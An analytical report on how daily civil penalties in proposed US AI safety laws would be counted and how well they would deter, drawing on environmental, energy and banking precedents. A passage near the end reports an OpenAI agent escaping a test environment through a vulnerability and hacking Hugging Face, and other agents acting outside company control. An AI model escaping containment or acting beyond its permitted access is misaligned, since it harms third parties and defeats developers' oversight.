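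Counting each item as a separate violation can produce a very large maximum penalty, as in the Third Circuit's *United States v. Reader's Digest Association, Inc.* (1981). The publisher had agreed to an FTC order against distributing "any confusingly simulated item of value," then mailed imitation checks and bonds to promote its sweepstakes. It argued that each bulk mailing was one violation, but the appeals court focused on the word "any" and counted every letter, for 17,940,521 violations. At $10,000 each, the maximum was about $179 billion. The trial judge had imposed $1.75 million, roughly ten cents a letter, and the appeals court upheld that sum.

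Three other judges of the court wanted to rehear the case. One of them, Judge Adams, warned that the same method could produce millions of dollars in penalties for a single newspaper press run. He doubted that Congress had intended that result and wanted clear statutory language before accepting it.

A similar dispute could arise over an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to "a third party," and a popular model has millions of users. If an order banned giving access to "any" user, a government lawyer could cite the Reader's Digest case to argue for counting users as well as days. A court would probably resist because the bill already counts continuing violations by the day, although the law in the Reader's Digest case did too. The Secretary could reduce this risk by wording the order as a ban on operating the model at all.

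One act can also break several rules. In *U.S. v. Smithfield* (1997), a water pollution case, a federal trial court counted a separate day for each permit limit that the defendants exceeded on the same date. An appeals court decision summarized by the Environmental Law Reporter (1990) likewise allowed one excessive discharge to count as a violation of both an average and a maximum limit. In a 1990 case against Tyson Foods, however, the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed separate penalties for different pollutants but refused to penalize the same pollutant under both a daily and a monthly limit, because that could mean two fines for one illegal act. An AI developer that skipped a promised test and then left the results out of its transparency report would cite Tyson to argue against two penalties.

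S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, sets a minimum penalty of $1 million "per day of the violation" but doesn't specify whether a developer that breaks two provisions owes that minimum once or twice. A developer that released a model without taking part in the bill's testing program would violate both the duty to take part and the ban on deployment, so it could owe at least $1 million a day or at least $2 million. The Clean Water Act once used similar wording, setting a maximum "per day of such violation," and judges disagreed about whether that capped the daily total when a factory broke several limits. Congress settled the matter in 1987 by changing the phrase to "per day for each violation."

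### Duties measured over a month or a quarter

Clean Water Act permits often limit a factory's average pollution over a month as well as its pollution on any one day. Gwaltney, a Virginia pork processor, exceeded its monthly average limits in 22 months and argued that each month should count as one day of violation. In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd.* (1986), the Fourth Circuit counted every day of those months except the days in the last month after the violations had stopped. The judges reasoned that because the law set penalties per day, a violation defined over a month should count for every day in it. Adding 13 breaches of daily limits brought the total to 666 days and the maximum penalty to $6.66 million. The trial judge had set the actual penalty at $1,285,322.

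Gwaltney had objected that a factory could face 30 days of penalties without ever breaking a daily limit. If it discharged 98 percent of its permitted average on 29 days and 180 percent on one day, it would exceed the monthly average. The judges answered that the formula sets only a maximum and that a trial judge could and should penalize such a factory less.

The Supreme Court later vacated the decision on a separate question, whether private groups could sue over violations that had already ended. The counting method survived, and the Eleventh Circuit adopted it in the Tyson case. The Third Circuit was less convinced in *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004), finding it odd that a month of moderate pollution could carry 30 times the maximum penalty for the worst single day. The judges kept the method for calculating the maximum, but told trial judges to compare a monthly violation with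 a serious daily one before choosing the actual penalty. They were "fairly confident that no one in Congress ever thought of the question," and sent the opinion to the relevant committees, asking them to clarify the law.

The FRONTIER Act creates a similar problem. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI models at least every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule. If a company skips one, the Gwaltney method could mean counting the whole quarter, about 90 days. The better reading starts the count when the summary becomes overdue, because the bill counts days on which a violation "continues" and the company has done nothing wrong before the deadline.

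The Gwaltney method fits the wording of S. 2938 better, but judges may hesitate to use it when they cannot reduce the resulting penalty. The Environmental Law Reporter (1987) summarizes a case under the Clean Air Act's fuel rules, in which the law required a fixed penalty of $10,000 for each day. The court declined to follow the monthly-average cases because they had calculated only the maximum possible penalty. The same objection applies to a minimum of $1 million a day.

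Missing records can also raise the count. In another pollution case in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), a company had not filed its quarterly monitoring reports, so nobody could tell whether it had met its quarterly limits. The court presumed that it had violated them throughout, calculated a maximum penalty of $9.77 million, and imposed a tenth of that. Gwaltney's reports showed 13 violations of daily limits but not their dates, and the judges required the company to prove that some had occurred on the same day. Courts would likely treat AI developers similarly, since developers usually hold the only logs of when a safeguard was switched off.

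### Who decides the number of days

In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties under the Clean Water Act has a constitutional right to a jury trial on liability, but that the judge sets the amount, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case (1987). Under the FRONTIER Act, a jury could therefore decide whether a developer reported an incident late, and the judge would choose a penalty up to the maximum. It is less clear who would decide the number of days. That number is a fact about the violation, which suggests that the jury should decide it, but it is mainly used to calculate the maximum penalty.

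Criminal fines follow a stricter rule. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine, including the number of days. A jury had convicted a gas company of storing mercury without a permit, and the law allowed a fine of $50,000 for each day. The government calculated a maximum of $38.1 million for 762 days, but the jury had not specified how many days the illegal storage lasted. In *Alleyne v. United States* (2013), the Court applied the same principle to facts that raise a mandatory minimum sentence.

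These decisions matter most for S. 2938, whose drafters did not make clear whether its fine is civil or criminal. If a court treated the fine as criminal, prosecutors would have to prove each day of violation to a jury. The FRONTIER Act's criminal clause has no daily multiplier, so a prosecutor seeking several fines for defying an emergency order would have to prove several violations.

### How far back the government can go

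Under section 2462 of title 28 of the US Code, the government has five years from the date a claim "first accrued" to sue for a civil penalty, unless Congress has set a different period. The FRONTIER Act does not set one. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission argued that in a fraud case the five years should begin when it discovers the fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and held that they begin when the fraud is complete, even if the government does not know about it.

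If a false statement in a transparency report is a single act, a developer that hides the truth for five years escapes the penalty. If the violation continues while the report is online, each day is a separate violation with its own five-year limitation period, and the government can still seek penalties for days in the last five years. That would limit the penalty for one continuing violation to about 1,826 days, or $1.8 billion at $1 million a day. The developer would argue that the claim first accrued on the day it published the report, so the whole claim expired five years later. The majority in the bakery case cited lower court rulings that go against this argument, including one in which the court found it irrelevant that the original purchases took place before the limitation period.

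Evidence of a violation may disappear before the legal claim expires. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from its published reports, but requires it to keep the redacted passages for at least five years after publication. If a report stays online for eight years, the developer could lawfully discard those passages after the fifth year, while days of a possible violation were still accumulating.

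## How large a penalty must be to deter

Under the main federal bills a violation can cost $1 million a day or more, but a company pays only if the government finds out, sues and wins. Economists therefore look at the expected penalty, the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A 10% chance of a $45 million fine is an expected penalty of $4.5 million, which won't deter a company that would gain $5 million by breaking the rule.

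The modern theory of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. The assumption probably fits a large company better than a burglar, since the company has lawyers and accountants who can estimate the odds.

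Becker noted that people with experience in the courts generally thought a higher chance of conviction reduced crime more than a harsher punishment did. None of the prominent theories explained why. For a company that cares only about its average costs, doubling the chance of a fine should have the same effect as doubling the fine.

### The chance of a fine that makes compliance pay

Imagine a developer that gains G dollars a day by selling a model without a required test. The fine is $1 million a day, and p is the probability that the government catches the developer and collects the fine for the whole period. After 30 days the developer has gained 30 × G and expects to pay 30 × p × $1 million. The number of days cancels out, so the violation is profitable whenever:

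G > p × $1 million

The break-even probability is therefore G divided by $1 million. The table also gives it for daily penalties of $200,000 and $10 million. A company would pay $200,000 a day if judges imposed a fifth of the $1 million maximum, roughly the share that the trial judge imposed in the Gwaltney pollution case. The $10 million figure is the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum for defying an emergency order.

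| Gain per day | Break-even chance at $200,000 a day | At $1 million a day | At $10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| $500,000 | No chance is high enough | 50% | 5% |
| $1 million | No chance is high enough | 100% | 10% |
| $5 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | 50% |

A fine of $1 million a day can deter a developer that saves $10,000 a day by breaking the law, even if the government catches very few offenders, but no level of enforcement would make it deter one that gains $5 million a day. For gains between these amounts, deterrence depends on enforcement and on how close to the maximum judges set the fine. S. 2938 has an advantage because its $1 million is a minimum, so a developer cannot count on a lenient judge to set a lower fine.

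Unlike a single fine, a daily penalty also increases as a violation continues and the gain from it grows. If a California court treated a long violation of SB 53 as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million. A company gaining $100,000 a day would make that much in ten days and would profit from any longer violation, even if it were certain to pay.

The gain from skipping a test is usually much smaller than the revenue from the model. If the test takes three weeks, the developer gains only what it would have lost by waiting, and many customers would have kept paying for the older model in the meantime. The gain stops growing after three weeks, because the developer could by then have been selling a tested model, but the penalty may keep growing. A developer that gains $5 million a day for 21 days makes $105 million. If the untested model stays on sale for 300 days and every day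 counts, the maximum penalty at $1 million a day is $300 million, and a 35% chance of paying it is enough to cancel the gain. The penalty can reach that size only if the court treats a skipped test as a continuing violation, which the FRONTIER Act leaves unclear. If the court counts only one day, the maximum penalty is $1 million, far less than the gain.

### Fines based on harm and fines based on gain

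The calculation so far has ignored the harm that a violation might do to other people. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, give a rule for setting a fine by the harm:

Fine = harm ÷ probability of paying

If a violation does $10 million of harm and the government catches one offender in four, the fine should be $40 million. The expected penalty is then $10 million, the same as the harm, so a company will commit the violation only if it gains more than the harm it does to everyone else. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had essentially the same idea in 1789. If collecting the fine costs the government money, that amount should be added to the fine.

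A fine based on gain is instead meant to stop the violation altogether, so it has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of paying. If a company would make $30 million from the same violation, the $40 million fine would not stop it, because a 25% chance of paying makes the expected penalty only $10 million. The fine would have to be more than $120 million.

An economist who compares only total gain and total harm would let this company go ahead, since it gains $30 million and does $10 million of harm. Someone who thinks a company should never skip the test would want the higher fine. Looking at gain also has a practical advantage, because a company's accounts give some idea of what it saved, while nobody can say with much confidence how much damage a new model might do.

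The harm-based rule also applies to risks. Suppose skipping a test creates a 1% chance of an accident that causes $1 billion in damage, roughly the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic property damage. The expected harm is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million.

| Chance that the developer pays | Fine that matches the expected harm | Days of violation needed at $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | 10 |
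| 50% | $20 million | 20 |
| 10% | $100 million | 100 |
| 1% | $1 billion | 1,000 |

For a risk of this size, $1 million a day is a reasonable maximum if violations last for months and the government catches at least one violation in ten. It is far too low for a violation that counts as a single day, even if the developer is certain to pay.

The rate also looks inadequate for much larger disasters. A 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the developer has a 10% chance of paying, the fine should be $10 billion, which daily penalties would take more than 27 years to reach. The usual five-year limit on federal penalty claims would cap one continuing violation at about $1.8 billion. However, a fine far below $10 billion can still deter a company that gains only $20 million from skipping the test.

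Congress could make up for weak enforcement with a very large fine. Under the simplest version of Becker's theory, the best policy is the highest possible fine with a low chance of having to pay it, because inspectors cost money and raising the fine in a statute doesn't. Polinsky and Shavell describe several reasons to set a lower fine. People may think it unfair to ruin one company for something that many others got away with. Offenders who dislike risk suffer more from a small chance of ruin than the average fine suggests. Shareholders and customers who had nothing to do with the violation also bear part of a company's fine.

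### Why a company should pay more for a second day

Polinsky and Shavell give another reason not to set every penalty at the maximum, using kidnapping as an example. If kidnappers face the same sentence whether or not they kill their victim, they have no legal reason to spare them. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the extra discouragement that comes from punishing a worse act more heavily.

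A daily penalty can deter further delay after a company has missed a deadline. Under a flat $1 million fine, the company faces no larger fine if it waits another month. If the fine is $1 million per day and the company has a 50% chance of paying it, each further day has an expected cost of $500,000. A company that saves less than that per day by delaying is better off complying today, however long it has already waited.

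This reasoning can fail when complying would reveal the violation. Consider again the developer that fails to report stolen model weights. It thinks the government has a 10% chance of ever learning of the theft, and would do so when the report was a year overdue. Staying silent therefore has an expected penalty of 10% of $365 million, or $36.5 million. If the developer reports the theft ten days late, it admits to a violation with a maximum penalty of $10 million, so reporting is cheaper. If it is already 60 days late, the maximum is $60 million and silence is cheaper. Silence becomes the cheaper choice after about 37 days, so the daily penalty encourages a late report before then and discourages one afterwards.

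A discount for companies that report their own violations would fix this. Polinsky and Shavell suggest setting the fine for self-reporting slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent, which in this example means just under $36.5 million. The company then prefers to report, and the violation still costs it almost as much as before. The government saves the cost of an investigation and may be able to limit the damage, as it can with early notice of an oil spill. The FRONTIER Act's penalty clauses have no such discount. A judge could reduce the penalty for good faith, but a company deciding on day 60 whether to call the Commerce Department would not know by how much.

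A daily penalty also adds little deterrence when the company cannot undo what it did, as the U.S. Supreme Court suggested in the Continental Baking case. Once a developer has published the weights of an untested model, it cannot get back the copies other people have. The only useful deterrent is then the total penalty the company expects before it publishes. A large single fine would be more suitable than a daily one, and a court order against publication would be better still if the government knew in time.

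Late discovery also weakens deterrence. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a $100 million fine due in four years is equivalent to about $57 million today. By then, the executive who skipped the test may have left the company with a bonus for launching on time. If a violation continues, the added daily penalties can outweigh the effect of delay. The fine for a one-day violation stays at $1 million, so its present value falls with each year of delay, and after five years it can no longer be imposed.

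### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that could cause more damage than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who risks a $100,000 judgment treats it as a $30,000 judgment, because that is all he can lose. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on safety.

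If an AI developer with $200 million in assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, the expected harm is $10 million. But the developer can lose at most $200 million, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. It would refuse to spend $5 million on a test that removes the risk, even though the test would prevent $10 million in expected harm.

A fine for skipping the test avoids this problem. It only has to equal the expected harm of $10 million divided by the chance that a violator pays, rather than the full $1 billion. If the government catches half of all violators, the fine should be $20 million. The developer can afford that, and would face an expected penalty of $10 million for skipping a $5 million test. Polinsky and Shavell count this among the main advantages of penalizing dangerous acts before any harm occurs. It is probably the best economic argument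 for the conduct-based fines in the AI bills.

The same limit applies when enforcement is weak. If the developer has a 5% chance of paying, the fine must be $200 million to match the expected harm, which is everything the developer owns. Below 5%, no fine the developer could pay would match the expected harm. Below 2.5%, even the risk of losing everything is not enough to make the developer spend $5 million on the test.

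A developer with $200 million in assets would owe all of them after 200 days at $1 million a day. Additional days would cost it nothing, so the penalty would give it no further reason to end a violation that had already lasted more than six months. A startup that expects to fail unless its next model succeeds may reach that point much sooner, since its owners have little left to lose.

S. 2938 would impose penalties that developers cannot pay more often than the FRONTIER Act would, because its minimum of $1 million a day applies to developers of any size and could bankrupt a university spinoff within weeks. Large developers can pay ordinary fines, but any of them could be unable to pay for a severe enough catastrophe, such as a pandemic that a model helped someone start.

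Shavell discusses several other remedies, each with a drawback. One is to require companies to carry liability insurance. If insurers can see how careful each company is, they will charge careless companies more, which gives those companies a reason to improve. If insurers can't see this, insured companies may take less care than before, because the insurer pays for accidents. Reports from outside auditors could give insurers of AI developers some of the information they need, although neither FRONTIER Act penalty clause depends on insurance.

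A government could also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines this approach. Such a requirement keeps out companies that could not pay, including some that would have operated safely. In AI, it would favor developers that are already rich. Extending liability to a parent company or another firm that controls the developer avoids this problem, but only if that firm has money and can actually influence what the developer does. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to extended liability in its emergency orders, which bind a developer's affiliates.

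Safety rules such as mandatory testing depend on the regulator knowing which precautions work. And a company that takes every required precaution pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may still build more dangerous models than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

### A fee or a prohibition

A fine can work as a price for an act that the law tolerates or as a sanction for one that it forbids, a distinction Robert Cooter drew in the 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*. As De Geest (2014) summarizes the argument in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, a price makes wrongdoers pay for the harm they do and suits activities that people want to reduce but not end. A sanction is meant to make wrongdoers stop and suits acts that nobody wants at any level, such as violence.

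The amount of a sanction does not need to be set as precisely as the amount of a price. If a pollution fee, which is a kind of price, is too low, factories pollute too much, and if it is too high, they close when they should have stayed open. With a sanction, costs jump as soon as someone crosses the legal line, so most people stay well clear of it, and a moderately larger or smaller fine does not change what they do. They respond much more when lawmakers move the line. If the AI bills impose sanctions in this sense, Congress should worry less about whether the figure is $1 million or $2 million and more about exactly what counts as a violation.

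Hiding from the government that model weights were stolen has no benefit the public would want to preserve, so a sanction fits. Releasing a powerful model is harder to classify because the model can do a lot of good as well as harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification organizations are to weigh expected benefits against catastrophic risk, which is close to the reasoning behind a price. Yet the same $1 million maximum applies to a late report and to a very large developer's breach of its verification duties.

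Whether a fine rises for repeat offenders suggests whether it is a sanction or a price. De Geest points out that speeding tickets usually cost more for repeat offenders. A price would not rise, because the second speeding trip is no more dangerous than the first. By this test, New York and Illinois impose sanctions, since they raise the maximum to $3 million for later violations. The FRONTIER Act's daily maximum does not rise as a violation continues or for repeat violations, so a wealthy company could more easily treat it as a fee.

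A fine acts as a price when a company would rather pay it than comply. If a company earns $20 million a day from a model that the Secretary of Commerce has suspended, a $10 million daily fine still leaves it $10 million a day ahead. This is why the FRONTIER Act adds injunctions and prison to the fines for defying an emergency order. A company cannot simply pay to keep defying an injunction, because a court can raise the penalties for contempt until it complies.

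Polinsky and Shavell recommend using fines as much as possible before resorting to prison, because a fine only transfers money, while prison costs the public money and harms the prisoner. They make an exception for employees who can do more harm than they could pay for. An employer can threaten these employees only with the loss of money or their jobs, so the threat of prison may control them better. An engineer who keeps a suspended model running is a good example of such an employee.

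De Geest also predicts that people who want to profit from harmful conduct will respond to strict rules by choosing forms of it that are hard to classify. An executive who steals $10 million goes to prison, but one who receives the same amount through a complicated bonus formula may keep it, because courts cannot easily tell whether the bonus was deserved. A developer that faces fines for breaking its own safety framework could similarly avoid penalties by writing vague promises. The first public complaint under California's law centered on a dispute over this kind of wording.

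### Raising the chance of a penalty

A regulator can make a fine more effective by catching more violations. Suppose that tips and news reports expose 5% of skipped tests. At $1 million a day, the fine deters only developers that gain less than $50,000 a day from skipping a test. If a yearly audit independently exposes 60%, the combined rate is 62%, and the fine deters any developer that gains less than $620,000 a day. Without the audit, Congress would need a fine of $12.4 million a day for the same effect.

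The audits and verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act could do more to deter violations than the dollar amounts, if they work. A verification organization would have to refer any finding of imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours. A yearly audit is slower and can only find breaches of promises specific enough to check. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a client.

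*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly describes SB 53 as relying on developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The report does not calculate a deterrent fine, but much of its advice would make developers more likely to pay one. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state must also decide how detailed safety frameworks have to be, which affects how easily anyone can prove that a company broke one.

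Some violations are easy to detect without an audit. If a developer sells a model to the public without taking part in S. 2938's testing program, the Department of Energy can tell from its own records. The chance of detection is close to 100%, so the $1 million daily minimum should deter almost any developer that gains less than that each day. Violations are harder to detect when a model stays inside the company. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but criticizes it for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI notes that without such disclosure, the government can't know with confidence what companies are creating before they deploy it.

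Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote in a letter that the agent got out through a software vulnerability and that OpenAI had failed to confirm the environment was secure. They cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not notice for a week.

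A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident, like the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, gives the company no reason to look for incidents. A developer with poor monitoring would learn of incidents later, or never, and so have fewer reports to file. Higher fines for late reports would make this worse. The remedy is a separate duty to monitor, with its own penalty, and an auditor who checks that the monitoring works. The FRONTIER Act provides part of this remedy if a company promises such monitoring in its framework.

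Employees often know about a violation long before an auditor does. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Engineers who aren't sure the law covers them may well stay silent. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, so it would not protect them.

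Polinsky and Shavell show that court errors weaken deterrence in two ways. Clearing guilty companies lowers the expected cost of breaking the rule, and penalizing innocent ones lowers the benefit of obeying it. If courts wrongly clear 20% of the guilty companies that come before them and wrongly penalize 10% of the innocent ones, a $1 million fine deters only as well as a $700,000 fine would with perfect courts. For a company that gains $100,000 a day by breaking the rule, the break-even chance of detection rises from 10% to about 14%. The risk of a wrongful fine may also lead some companies to take more precautions than are worthwhile. Vague duties probably increase both kinds of error, which is a point against a standard as loose as the FRONTIER Act's test of adequate safety.

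Settlements also weaken deterrence, because a company settles only when it expects to do better than it would at trial. They leave other developers without a ruling on what the law means, which would be a serious loss in the first years of an AI statute, when it is unclear whether a skipped test counts as one violation or as a new violation each day.

### Enforcement of the state laws so far

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to have an enforcement record, and that record is short. No fine under the law appears to have become public by the end of November 2026.

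The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the model had reached the framework's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity, and the framework calls for special protection against such models deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

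If a company can release a model and explain at the same time what its framework meant, a government lawyer will find it hard to prove a violation. The chance of paying a fine could then be low even when everyone knows what the company did. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, but that helps only if the framework is clear enough to show that a statement is misleading.

OpenAI would have faced no penalty for not reporting the Hugging Face hack even with a higher fine or better detection, because it had no duty to report it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The fine was therefore zero, even though the government and the public knew about the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed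 SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Newsom vetoed.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53.

Officials meanwhile turned to other laws. The states that wrote to OpenAI in August said it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for information, Duball reported on October 2 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By then OpenAI had disclosed more cases of agents acting outside its control.

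Bonta sued OpenAI in November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. A large judgment would give developers a strong reason to secure their test environments. But it would be weak evidence of whether SB 53's reporting fines deter anyone, because the state had already said that the hack fell below the reporting threshold.

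The sequence suggests that a developer should not estimate its risk from SB 53 alone. A serious incident can bring an investigation and a lawsuit within four months, even when SB 53 did not require a report. But quiet violations, such as a skipped test or an incident that stayed inside the laboratory, leave no hacked company to complain. The fines exist for these cases, and no one can yet estimate from the public record how often California would catch them.

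## Daily penalties in other US industries

US law already allows penalties of more than $1 million a day. An electricity or gas company can owe up to about $1.58 million per violation per day, and a bank up to about $2.5 million a day. Banks and consumer lenders face penalties this large only for knowing misconduct, but an energy company can face them for an honest mistake. This makes the energy rules the closest precedent for the FRONTIER Act, whose $1 million maximum also applies to most violations regardless of fault.

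The table gives rounded maximum penalties at 2025 levels. Agencies normally raise these maximums for inflation every year, but a government shutdown left the White House budget office without the October 2025 price data that the formula requires. Its director, Vought (2026), told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts. The energy figures come from *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The bank figures come from *Notification of Inflation Adjustments for Civil Money Penalties* (2025) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

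| Field | Maximum | Limit on a related series | Higher maximum for worse intent? | Factors the law lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas markets | $1.58 million per violation per day | None | No | Seriousness, efforts to fix the violation |
| Banks, top tier | $2.51 million per day, or 1% of assets if less | None | Yes | Resources and good faith, gravity, history, justice |
| Consumer finance, top tier | $1.44 million per day | None | Yes | As for banks, plus harm to consumers |
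| Nuclear plants | $372,000 per violation per day | None | No | None |
| Pipelines | $273,000 per violation per day | $2.7 million | No | Gravity, culpability, history, good faith, effect on the business |
| Clean Air Act | $124,000 per violation per day | None in court | No | Seriousness, duration, company size, economic benefit and others |
| Clean Water Act | $68,000 per violation per day | None in court | No | Seriousness, economic benefit, history, good faith and others |
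| Federal Trade Commission orders | $53,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted | None | No | None |
| Vehicle safety | $27,900 per violation, counted daily for some reporting failures | $139 million | No | Gravity, number of vehicles, company size and others |

The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order is about four times the highest figure in the table. It is hard to say whether this would be the highest in federal law, because the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, knows of no comprehensive database of the agencies that can impose civil penalties (*Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2026).

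Congress set the energy maximum at $1 million in 2005, and inflation adjustments have since raised it by more than half. A new $1 million maximum would start 37% below the energy one. It would also rise with inflation, because the adjustment law covers any penalty that has a maximum amount in federal law and that an agency enforces. The minimum in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, fits that definition poorly because the law refers to a "specific monetary amount" or a maximum, and the bill has neither.

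A limit on the total penalty for a related series of violations stops the penalty from growing. A pipeline company reaches its limit after ten days. A port operator can reach its limit in two days under the maritime security law (*46 USC 70119*), which sets a maximum of $25,000 a day but only $50,000 for a continuing violation, before inflation adjustments. After that, the operator owes nothing extra for staying in breach all year. The AI bills have no such limit, which preserves the incentive to comply but allows totals in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

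Energy companies face the $1.58 million rate for only some breaches. The same regulations set a maximum of $28,618 a day for breaking the terms of a hydroelectric license. The maximum for willfully failing to file certain reports or obey certain orders is $3,738 per violation, not per day. The FRONTIER Act applies one rate to nearly all its transparency duties, including reporting.

### The increase after the Western energy crisis

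In 2000 and 2001, California suffered blackouts and extreme electricity prices, and investigators later found that Enron and other companies had manipulated the market. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, had little power to fine them. Under the Federal Power Act, it could impose civil penalties for violations of only four sections, none of which dealt with market manipulation, and the maximum was $10,000 a day.

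The Energy Policy Act of 2005 multiplied that maximum by 100 and extended it to all of the Federal Power Act's rules on interstate wholesale power, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Enforcement of certain provisions*. The same law also banned manipulation of electricity markets.

A later case against the British bank Barclays shows how weak a deterrent the old penalty would have been. FERC estimated that Barclays gained $34.9 million by manipulating prices on 655 trading days, counting each trading location separately, or about $53,000 a day. Barclays would have kept most of that gain even if it had been certain to pay the old maximum of $10,000 a day. With a maximum of $1 million a day, a 6% chance of paying it is enough to cancel the gain.

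### How FERC turns a maximum into a figure

FERC uses published guidelines to choose a penalty within the legal maximum. It modeled them on the guidelines that federal judges use to sentence companies for crimes, and explained them in its *Revised Policy Statement on Penalty Guidelines* (2010).

FERC first sets a base penalty equal to the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of violation levels, the company's gain, or the loss that the violation caused, according to Mondaq's *FERC Issues Civil Penalty Guidelines*. It then gives the company a culpability score, which starts at five points. Size, the involvement of senior staff, and earlier offenses add points, while cooperation and self-reporting subtract them. An effective compliance program can remove up to three points, according to Jones Day's *FERC's Revised Penalty Guidelines* (2010). The score determines a low and a high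 multiplier, and FERC multiplies the base penalty by each to get the penalty range.

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2013) applies the method to Barclays. The bank's traders bought and sold electricity in the western United States, often at a loss, to move a daily price index that determined the payoff on larger financial bets the bank held.

- **Base penalty:** $139.3 million, the amount implied by FERC's range and its staff's estimate of the harm to the market.
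- **Culpability score:** 11. Barclays started with five points and received five more for its size and the role of senior staff, then two for its recent settlement over manipulating the London Interbank Offered Rate, a benchmark interest rate. Cooperation took off one.
- **Range:** $278.6 million to $557.2 million, from multipliers of 2 and 4.
- **Penalty:** $435 million, a little above the midpoint.

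The law allowed a larger penalty. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs Barclays To Pay $435 Million in Civil Penalties* puts the statutory maximum at $655 million or more, assuming one violation on each of the 655 days. FERC also ordered the bank to give up the $34.9 million (disgorgement). FERC does not subtract disgorgement from the penalty, because returning a profit only puts the company back where it started.

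Barclays argued that it should owe no penalty if FERC's staff could not prove that the trades had harmed the market. FERC replied that Congress had authorized penalties for unlawful conduct whether or not it caused harm, and that harm was just one way to measure how serious a violation was. Supporters of the AI bills could make the same argument about a company that skips a safety test without causing an accident.

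Electric utilities had raised a related objection to the guidelines in 2010. Their trade group, the Edison Electric Institute, said a method based on criminal sentencing was poorly suited to accidental breaches of complicated rules. The utilities worried most about grid reliability standards, which they could violate through a documentation error. FERC answered that Congress had not limited the $1 million penalty to deliberate violations, but it cut the starting level for reliability violations from 16 to six and gave more weight to the risk of harm.

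Like AI safety rules, grid reliability rules try to prevent rare accidents, so they are a better comparison than market manipulation rules. FERC can partly measure a reliability failure by the electricity that customers did not receive. An AI regulator has no comparable measure of the danger from an untested model, so it would have to rely more on a table of violation levels and less on measured gain or loss.

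If FERC's guidelines suggest a penalty of $2 million to $4 million for a single violation that lasted one day, FERC can still impose only $1 million, the legal maximum. The FRONTIER Act would set the same maximum for an AI developer's one-day violation, however dangerous the model. The guidelines also let FERC reduce a penalty that would "substantially jeopardize the continued existence" of a company, even if paid in installments.

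### What Barclays paid

Barclays had chosen a procedure in which FERC assesses a penalty and then has to ask a federal court to confirm it, so FERC could not collect the $435 million on its own. The bank did not pay, and FERC sued in October 2013.

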